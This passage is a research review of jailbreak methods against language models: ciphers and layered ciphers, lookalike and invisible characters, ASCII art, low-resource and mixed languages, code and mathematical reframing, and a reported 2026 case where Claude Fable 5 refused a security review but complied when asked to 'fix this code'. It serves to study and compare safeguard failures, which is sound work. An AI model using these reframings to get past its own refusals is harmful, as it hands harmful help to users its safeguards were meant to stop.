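| Difficulty | Follows harmless requests (*f*) | Refuses harmful requests (*q*) | Answers harmful requests (*f* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 20% |
| Moderate | 80% | 25% | 55% |
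| High | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Extreme | 3% | 0% | 3% |

The attack works best at intermediate difficulty, where the model still understands most requests but has stopped recognising or refusing the harmful ones. The safeguard still works on easier mappings, and on extremely hard ones the model understands too little to give a harmful answer. If the model kept refusing harmful requests for as long as it could understand them, *f* and *q* would fall together and there would be no peak. A more capable model keeps *f* high on harder mappings, which moves any peak towards them, but the height of the peak also depends on *q*.

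It is less clear why *q* falls first. Huang and colleagues propose *computational overload*, in which the model has to translate, answer and check for harm all at once, and checks less well when translation takes up too much of its capacity. In support, they found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped steadily as the mappings got harder. They present this explanation as a departure from mismatched generalization.

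The evidence doesn't clearly distinguish the two explanations, because a random alphabet is both hard to use and absent from safety training. But they suggest different remedies. If overload is the cause, letting the model work out the plain text before it answers should restore refusals, even without new safety examples. The newest result suggests this is right, though it is based on only five tries per condition. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that mappings taught in the prompt drew gibberish from weaker models and harmful answers from some recent ones, and that making a model reason first prevents this. Developers cannot turn off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out by June 2026.

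Even this would not show which explanation is right. Both predict that reasoning should help, because a request written out in English is also a familiar one.

Huang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that more capable models are more severely affected. They plotted attack success on 35 requests against each model's MMLU score under the same mapping. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the more capable model had the higher peak in attack success. The Gemini models had no turning point, and attack success kept rising as the mappings got easier.

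Their larger experiment gives less support to the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. GPT-4o was slightly less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The related claim that more capable models take harder mappings to defeat also holds only in part. The mappings the researchers chose were harder for the two larger Claude models than for Haiku, but equally hard for both GPT-4o models.

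### Layers, and whether better reasoning makes models less safe

Experienced attackers often combine methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise both requests and answers, and some combine several strategies. The sample was chosen for variety, so it can't be used to estimate how common ciphers are, but it does show that skilled attackers still use them.

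Handa and colleagues tested the simplest kind of stacking, which adds a second cipher to their word-substitution cipher. They applied the second cipher to the request, the list of word meanings, or both. With four choices of second cipher, this made twelve combinations. The table gives each model's highest success rate on the same 50 requests.

| Model | Best single cipher | Best layered cipher | Layered requests decoded |
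|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 78% | Up to 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60% | 72% | Most |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 8% | Most |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% | 32% | 2% or fewer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 46% | 8% or fewer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 46% | 4% or fewer |

The second layer made the attack more effective on the models that could decode it and less effective on the others. This matches the curve, because one layer had already taken the weaker models to or past their peak, while GPT-4o was still below its peak. The weaker models still answered a fair number of requests they had not fully decoded, which again suggests that partial decoding can be enough.

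Handa and colleagues argued from results like GPT-4o's that better reasoning exposes models to more complex attacks. The conference abstract of *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* also concludes that models become "increasingly exploitable" as they get better at deciphering. GPT-5's results seriously weaken this argument. It decoded the layered texts more consistently than GPT-4o did, yet its worst result was 8%, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Under most of the other combinations, GPT-5's rate was between 0% and 4%.

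Even the increase from 0% to 8% is weak evidence, because it amounts to four requests out of 50. If single and layered ciphers were equally effective, all four successes would still come from layered ciphers about 6% of the time, and this was the best of twelve attempts. The automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, also made mistakes.

Handa and colleagues also rewrote the 50 requests to keep their alarming words but ask for something harmless, such as how to neutralise a poison. GPT-5 answered these correctly and was the most reliable of the models they tested, so its low rate doesn't seem to come from refusing everything in cipher.

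Reasoning is probably not the only cause, because OpenAI also changed its safety training for GPT-5. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from the same company, also reasons before it answers, yet the most effective single cipher succeeded against it 60% of the time. Some of that may be measurement error, because the judge often counted harmful material in the model's reasoning as an unsafe answer. But the contrast between the two models suggests that reasoning helps only if the model has also learned to refuse the harmful requests it decodes.

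Nguyen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the model safer against one layer of cipher but more vulnerable to additional layers, and its vulnerability peaked higher and at more layers than without reasoning. Their prompts also used a fictional framing, so the layers were not the only thing pushing the model to comply. The result still shows that reasoning can raise *f* more than *q*, and that it does not always make a model safer.

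Better reasoning therefore makes a model more vulnerable only if the model can now read disguised requests but does not refuse them as it would the plain versions. GPT-4o often failed to refuse the disguised requests it could read, while GPT-5 nearly always refused them, even though it was better at reading them.

### Lookalike letters, invisible characters and ASCII art

The last group of disguises changes the characters but not the language. In "breаd", the fourth letter is a Cyrillic "а" that looks the same as the Latin one. The computer stores it as a different character, so a filter for "bread" misses the word and the tokenizer probably splits it differently.

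*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read source code, describes lookalike characters, invisible characters, and control characters that reverse the order in which text appears on the screen. The study is about comprehension, not refusal, but the same tricks could affect a safeguard. Lookalikes have a partial remedy. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, publishes lists of easily confused characters, and software can use these to restore the ordinary letters before the text reaches a filter.

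Handa and colleagues got mixed results with more visible alterations. GPT-4o decoded 92% of the requests in leetspeak and answered 24% harmfully. When the researchers turned each letter upside down, so that "bread" became "qɹǝɐp", GPT-4o decoded 72% and answered 30% harmfully. Neither Llama model could decode the upside-down text, and each answered 6% harmfully. By 2025 leetspeak had almost stopped working on the strongest models. Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 3% on o4-mini and 0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

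Invisible characters can also carry a whole message, for example when a program uses one for 0 and another for 1 to write a hidden sentence in binary between two visible words. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test of whether models follow such hidden instructions, using harmless ones that ask for a particular word in reply. A 12-letter instruction takes 96 invisible characters. Some prompts give no hint, some name the characters, and some explain the whole rule, to separate models that find the message unaided from those that can decode it only with help. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds invisible characters to a harmful request, which still looks ordinary on the screen.

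ASCII art is harder for a model than for a person. It builds letters out of printed characters, such as this "B":

```
####
#   #
####
#   #
####
```

A person recognises a letter drawn in ASCII art at once, but a language model receives a sequence of hashes, spaces and line breaks and has to work out how they line up. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time were bad at this. GPT-4, the best of them, recognised 25% of single letters and digits, but only about 3% of strings of two to four characters.

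Their attack left most of the request in English and replaced only the word most likely to trigger a refusal with a drawing of that word. The bread question would become "How do I bake", followed by a drawing of the word "bread". With several fonts to choose from, the attack got answers with the highest harm rating to 52% of 50 requests across five models, compared with 1% for direct requests. The attack's rate was 32% on GPT-4 and 78% on GPT-3.5.

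This seems to break the first condition, since the models could hardly read the drawings. Jiang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. The model still has to recover the meaning, but it can do so without decoding the disguise. A variation they tried gives some support for this. When they stacked the letters vertically, which probably made them harder to recognise, average success fell from 52% to 31%.

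They also tested what happens when a model gets better at reading the disguise. They trained GPT-3.5 on ASCII art, without adding any safety examples, until its accuracy on single characters rose from 10% to 72%. The share of answers with the highest harm rating fell from 72% to 64%. With 50 requests, that is a difference of four answers, too few to show that reading practice makes a model safer. But the share did not rise, as it should have if better reading simply made models more vulnerable.

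## Low-resource and mixed languages

People choose to write in a cipher, but those who write to a chatbot in Swahili or Bengali are mostly just using their own language. If a model's refusals are weaker in these languages, that can affect users who never tried to get around its safeguards. The concern is greatest for *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training models. If refusals suffer from mismatched generalization, it should show up in these languages.

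### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, into twelve languages. They then translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows some of the results, with the four low-resource languages at the bottom.

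| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource languages worked, so it applies to an attacker who tries all four translations. The same calculation gave 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones.

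Some of GPT-4's replies were unclear because it only named the language, translated the request, or mistook a computer "script" for the text of a play. Among clear replies, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. Hmong looks safer in the table mainly because GPT-4 so often failed to give a usable reply. Yong and colleagues saw the harmful answers as mismatched generalization, but they included no harmless requests and relied on machine translation, so bad translations may have caused some of the confusion.

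They also tried a Base64 attack from Wei and colleagues' paper on the same instructions, and it worked 0.2% of the time. They suspected that OpenAI had already added protection against it, which would mean that OpenAI protected against a known encoding before it protected against requests in Zulu.

### Accidental exposure and deliberate attack

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished users who run into a weakness by accident from attackers who look for one. They built a test set, MultiJail, from 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages each made up more than 1% of it, and low-resource languages each made up less than 0.1%.

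In the accidental case, the model received the translated prompt and nothing else. GPT-4 judged the replies after Google had translated them into English.

| Language of the prompt | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

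Most of the prompts came from people trying to provoke bad behaviour, so only the choice of language is accidental here, and the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary Bengali speaker would see something harmful. They are relevant to cases such as a person in distress who asks about self-harm in Swahili and gets an answer that ChatGPT would have withheld in English.

To test deliberate attacks, Deng and colleagues added a popular role-play jailbreak, written in English, to harmful prompts. When the prompts were also in English, the jailbreak raised ChatGPT's unsafe response rate from 0.6% to 72% and GPT-4's from 1% to 28%. Translating only the harmful prompts into other languages raised the average rates to 81% and 41%. The role play therefore accounted for most of the increase, while the change of language added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4. When the researchers translated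 the role play as well, ChatGPT's rate fell to 59%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages, probably because the model could no longer interpret the jailbreak's instructions.

### Several languages in one prompt

Bilingual people often switch languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call *code-switching*. For example, "How do I kuoka Brot?" mixes English, Swahili and German to mean "How do I bake bread?" *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) used GPT-4o to merge ten translations of each MultiJail prompt into a single mixed one. The mixed prompts contained nearly eight languages on average, and about a fifth of their tokens were English. The table shows how often the replies contained unsafe content.

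| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 29% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20% | 41% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 9% | 3% |

The absolute unsafe rates look too high. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, the automatic judge flagged words of refusal in 99% of replies and unsafe content in 15%, so at least 14% of replies contained both. On the same English prompts, Deng and colleagues had found unsafe content in less than 1% of replies from an earlier version of the model. Comparisons between columns are more reliable because the same judge scored them all.

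Five of the six models did worst on the mixed prompts, although most of them understood these better than Javanese. GPT-4o, for example, gave relevant replies to 67% of the mixed prompts and 59% of the Javanese ones. The English words probably helped the models follow the request without triggering refusals as often as an all-English prompt would. Yoo and colleagues suspected that Claude was the exception because most of the prompts came from Anthropic's own red-teaming data, which the company may have used in training. They also tested three open models in different sizes and found that the larger versions understood the mixed prompts better and gave fewer harmful answers, which counts against the idea that ability alone makes a model more vulnerable.

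### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A higher rate of unsafe responses in Swahili could mean that the model is weaker in Swahili, that Swahili makes every prompt harder to handle safely, or that a few of the translations are bad. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. The Stanford team ran 16 commercial models with up to four randomness settings each, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored a response as safe if it refused the whole request, or if it refused the harmful part and gave only general information.

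The team then applied *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the configuration is the student, the prompt is the question, and a safe response is a correct answer. The chance that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

*P*(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ,L) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*_L + *τ*ᵢ,L)])

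The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- *θ*, how safe the configuration is in general
- *δ*, how much its safety changes in this language, compared with English
- *β*, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- *γ*, how much harder the language makes prompts in general
- *τ*, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language
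- *α*, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which *α* = 2.

| | English | Swahili, ordinary prompt | Swahili, troublesome prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, *θ* + *δ* | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Difficulty, *β* + *γ* + *τ* | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = −0.3 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 0.7 |
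| *α* × (ability − difficulty) | 2.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Chance of a safe response | 94% | 86% | 45% |

An overall unsafe rate would average the last two columns. In the model, the language accounts for a small loss, and a large one comes from a single prompt, which someone could inspect.

The data alone can't determine this division, because a general effect of Swahili could also show up as many small effects of individual prompts. The team therefore anchored the scale with 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages, and assumed that most values of *τ* were close to zero. The full model predicted held-out results well, scoring 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Leaving out *τ* lowered the score to 0.89. But the values of *τ* depend on the reference language. When the team replaced English with other languages, the lists of the 100 most troublesome cases shared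 only about 55 entries on average.

### The English reversal

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model, and two of the five for Claude. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count each model once. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

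The order hardly matters for DeepSeek, since only about 3% of its responses were unsafe overall. The difference was large for Grok, with 22% of responses unsafe in English and 12% in Bengali across all its configurations. The figures were 35% and 19% without reasoning, and 10% and 7% with it.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it couldn't understand the prompts. To check, the team used GPT-4.1 mini to find replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It found them in 2.2% of cases across the three low-resource languages. The second column below leaves out these replies and any requests the service had blocked.

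| Language | Unsafe, all Grok responses | Unsafe, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction barely changes the result. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the reversed configurations, and found detailed help in English where the low-resource version got a short refusal. This check would still miss cases where a model only partly understood a prompt and refused as a precaution. The study also had no matched harmless prompts, so it can't rule out that Grok refuses more prompts of every kind in Bengali.

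On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations showed the reversal, the same number as on MultiJail. Eight Grok configurations dropped off the list and eight from OpenAI were added. The reversal is therefore not peculiar to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts and languages.

Zhang and colleagues have no established explanation, but they suggest that developers may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Another possibility is that a developer trains a model to refuse less, using mostly English examples, and this training carries over to Bengali as poorly as training to refuse does in other models. That would also be mismatched generalization, but it would lead to more refusals in Bengali instead of fewer.

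### Causes of the differences

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, with slightly lower values for better-translated prompts. A few errors did have large effects. An English prompt about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one up in Bengali, so a model that answers it has not clearly failed. Human translators produced the set, but native speakers who rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations still found 40 that were poor or unintelligible.

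Zhang and colleagues also suggest that physical concepts carry over between languages less well than abstract ones. Among the 100 largest values of *τ*, theft had the highest average at 4.0, while discrimination had 2.2. But at least seven of the 18 theft entries come from the car question, and without those seven the theft average drops to about 2.1. Weapons and property crime still average 2.7, so some difference remains, but it is much smaller than the gap between theft and discrimination in the full list.

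Cultural differences may explain some of the other cases. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with very high *τ*. Some referred to the FBI or US Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Thirty prompts chosen for their extreme values can't show how common such mismatches are.

The evidence for missing safety data as a cause is more direct, because researchers have tried adding some. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, which ChatGPT itself had translated. About 150 of them dealt with unsafe requests. Outside English, the model's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, and from 81% to 60% with the role-play jailbreak. In further tests, a larger share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on ordinary tasks.

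Additional training data in low-resource languages need not teach a model what harm is. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 44% in low-resource ones. They also refused 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The *harm gap*, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same language, was therefore about 34 points in the low-resource languages. The models' internal activations still separated most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones, so in many cases the models seem to have detected the harm without refusing.

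The models may not have answered the other 56%, since a garbled reply also counts as a non-refusal. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) counted garbled replies separately. He tested the same three models and a fourth, Aya 23, on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. He later added 50 harmless Somali prompts and judged by hand whether the replies were helpful.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali |
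|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

Refusals fell sharply, but harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30 out of 400. Only nine of the 30 were in coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model most proficient in Somali. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. These models mostly failed to understand or write Somali, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read Base64.

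*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Pairs of safe and unsafe prompts share a local scenario, which avoids the FBI problem. Models often did not refuse the unsafe prompts, but handled the language too poorly to give a helpful answer. Fine-tuning on the new examples substantially improved safety, which again suggests that missing training data is part of the cause.

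### Does "fewer resources, less safe" still hold?

The rule holds for refusals in the small open models above. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, also reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in its four other languages. The rule is weaker for harmful answers, because a model can be too poor at a language to produce one.

The differences are smaller for languages in which the models are more fluent. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in ten languages. People judged whether each reply was acceptable, and the share of acceptable replies in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English. English was not always the safest, scoring about 8 points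 below the best other language on privacy for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The institutes also compared human judgements with an AI judge's, which differed on 19% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. The AI judge often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. Small differences between languages therefore deserve some caution in studies that rely on AI judges. In the Stanford study, people agreed with GPT-5.2 more than 93% of the time overall, though less closely in Bengali and Javanese than in English. An error of that size is unlikely to explain Grok's ten-point difference.

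Attacks can again reverse which languages are safer. The Stanford study found Grok 4.1 Fast least safe in English when the prompts were plain. But *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that under one attack the same model responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. Chinese is also a high-resource language, so a shortage of text is very unlikely to be the reason.

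For OpenAI's smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, the old rule still often held on MultiJail, although no more than 7% of any configuration's responses were unsafe across all ten languages. It did not hold for Grok and DeepSeek on that test. The evidence on larger commercial models is thin. In their 18-language test, Ma and colleagues measured how well the models judged other systems' content, and they included no language as poorly resourced as Swahili or Zulu. *HealMed* (2026) included both among its nine languages but asked only harmless medical questions. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash none, while the older GPT-4o refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer models evidently don't refuse every request in an unfamiliar language, but these results don't show how often they would refuse a harmful request in Zulu.

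## Code, mathematics and structured formats

Recasting a question as a programming or mathematical task, unlike translating it into Swahili or writing it in cipher, changes what the user seems to want. The words may stay legible, but the user seems to be asking for someone to finish a program, solve a problem or repair a file rather than answer a question.

Here is the bread question stored in three ways in Python:

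```python
request = "How do I bake bread?"
request = ["How", "do", "I", "bake", "bread?"]
request = ["bread?", "bake", "I", "do", "How"]
```

The first line stores the sentence whole, the second stores it word by word, and the third stores the words in reverse order. Anyone can read all three, and a filter for "bread" catches them. But if one of these lines is in an unfinished program with a gap where the baking steps should go, a model that completes the program will write the recipe as part of an ordinary coding task.

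Either of Wei and colleagues' explanations could apply here. Refusal training may include few half-written programs (mismatched generalization), or the model's tendency to finish code may compete with its tendency to refuse (competing objectives).

### CodeAttack

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) placed the 520 AdvBench instructions in unfinished Python programs, storing each instruction in the three ways shown above, and gave the programs to eight models of the time. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95% of the time. The table gives the attack success rates.

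| Model | Whole sentence | Words in order | Words in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety weakens as a request moves further from natural language. The averages fit this conclusion, but the last increase, from 68% to 78%, comes entirely from Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4. The other five models gave fewer harmful answers when the words were in reverse. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller ones often treated a single word as the whole task. This looks like the rise and fall that Huang and colleagues found with letter mappings, where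 more disguise helps the attack only until the model can no longer follow the request.

Distance from natural language also can't explain the results in the first column, where GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and CodeLlama answered about nine in ten instructions written in the program as plain English sentences. For those models, the change of task probably mattered more than the change of form. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, answered 93% of the whole-sentence instructions, compared with 40% for Llama 2 70B.

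Ren and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches a model to put finishing the program ahead of safety. To test this, they added an unrelated, harmless sorting program to the prompt. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the newer GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. With 50 requests, those increases amount to five and nine more answers, which is modest support for their explanation.

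They also argue that safety carries over less well to less popular programming languages, because Claude 2's rate rose from 24% in Python to 74% in Go. But its rate was already 72% in C++, which they count as a popular language, so something other than popularity must account for most of the increase. The rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 hardly changed.

The attack has become much less effective since then. When other researchers ran it in 2026 on eight later models, it succeeded 28% of the time on average, and only 4% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

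### CodeMimicry

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) introduced a method of that name and compared it with CodeAttack. CodeAttack used a fixed pattern, which developers can learn to recognise. CodeMimicry has a second language model write a new program for each request and revise it after a failure, up to five attempts in all.

Across the eight models, the method succeeded on an average of 96.25% of 50 AdvBench requests and 96.07% of 70 requests from HarmBench, another standard test set. The first attempt worked 75.5% of the time on AdvBench, so repeated tries explain only part of the result. An answer counted as a success only if the chat version of GPT-5 gave it the highest harm score.

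| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% |

These rates are very high, but all eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models that the leading developers released in 2026.

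Liang and colleagues attribute the results to a "safety generalization lag", their name for mismatched generalization in code. Their own tests suggest this is only part of the explanation. The text around each program included wording that discouraged refusals. Removing that wording cut success on GPT-4o from 90% to 32%, and with the program alone it was 36%. So on this model, more than half of the effect depended on the sort of pressure Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

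Much of the harmful meaning was also in the programs' comments, which are notes in ordinary prose that the computer ignores. When Liang and colleagues removed the comments before giving the programs to three models, the attack's success rate fell from 90–98% to 20–26%. The models had apparently failed to refuse requests written in English because the requests were surrounded by code.

Removing comments probably works as a defence partly by deleting the request, which would leave the model with nothing to refuse. The defence seems easy to apply, but it would also delete the notes in which honest programmers explain what they want.

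A defence called SelfDefend, using GPT-4o as the detector, cut the attack's success rate to between 4% and 14% across the eight models. On GPT-4o itself, the rate fell from 90% to 12%. GPT-4o had completed most of the harmful programs, but it could evidently recognise them when its task was to look for harm. This suggests that the attack worked by changing the model's task, since GPT-4o could read the code well enough. These rates don't measure how often the detector flags harmless code.

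### Mathematical notation and mathematical problems

Mathematics makes it easier to distinguish changing how a request looks from changing what kind of task it is. Scattering symbols through the bread question, as in "How ∀ do I ∑ bake bread?", leaves it as readable as before. Someone could instead define a set of things a cook can do with flour, water and yeast, state which must come before which, and ask for a sequence that ends in a loaf. This second version is a real mathematical problem and doesn't contain the original question.

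Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested both real and superficial mathematical reformulations of harmful requests. For the real ones, a helper model turned each request into a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. For the superficial ones, a program added symbols or split the request into the terms of an equation. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar set.

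They tried the reformulations on eight models but the superficial versions on only four, so the table also gives averages for those four alone.

| Form of the request | HarmBench, all models tested | HarmBench, same four | JailbreakBench, all models tested | JailbreakBench, same four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Notation only | 11% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Real reformulation | 46% | 56% | 56% | 64% |

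Notation alone made almost no difference on average. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it seemed to lower the success rate on HarmBench, from 11% for unaltered requests to between 0% and 3%. Reformulation raised Claude's rate to between 51% and 57%.

The quantum mechanics version worked less well than the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its labels often kept words that hinted at the original request, which would help a safeguard recognize it. The problems may also have been too difficult, especially for Vicuna-13B, a small older model that they think is weak at mathematics. It answered 21% of the quantum problems from HarmBench and 45% of the set theory ones.

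The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reformulation. The researchers point out that the two kinds of prompt also differed in length, complexity and formatting, and their accompanying instructions differed too. A helper model may also soften a request while rewriting it, making an answer to the new problem less harmful than an answer to the original question. An automatic judge, GPT-5 nano, made all the decisions, and no human checked them.

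Zhang and colleagues report that newer models resisted better, which is true of OpenAI's models but not of Google's. GPT-5 answered between 13% and 32% of the reformulated HarmBench requests, depending on the type of problem, while GPT-4o mini answered between 50% and 60%. Some of that improvement may come from a filter that blocks certain biology and weapons requests before they reach GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered between 58% and 67%, slightly more than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

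One paper proposes, but does not test, a defence in which a separate model restates each mathematical problem in ordinary language before a safety check. The restating model would have to work out what each problem is about, which is harder than decoding Base64 because no fixed rule recovers the original request.

### The Fable 5 code-repair episode

In June 2026 a dispute over two ways of asking for help with code led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write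 code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

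The best-known details come from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who had been shown the research paper privately by Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Fortune (2026) attributed the same details to her, so they rest largely on her account.

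She says the model helped to produce scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says it helped to produce a demonstration of an exploit. Both could be right, because a natural way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw, and a script that does this will trigger it on any unpatched copy of the program.

Moussouris argued that none of this bypassed a safeguard. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at that work. She also pointed out that foreign and open-weight models, which export controls cannot reach, would soon have the same ability.

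Anthropic's own tests support much of her case. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

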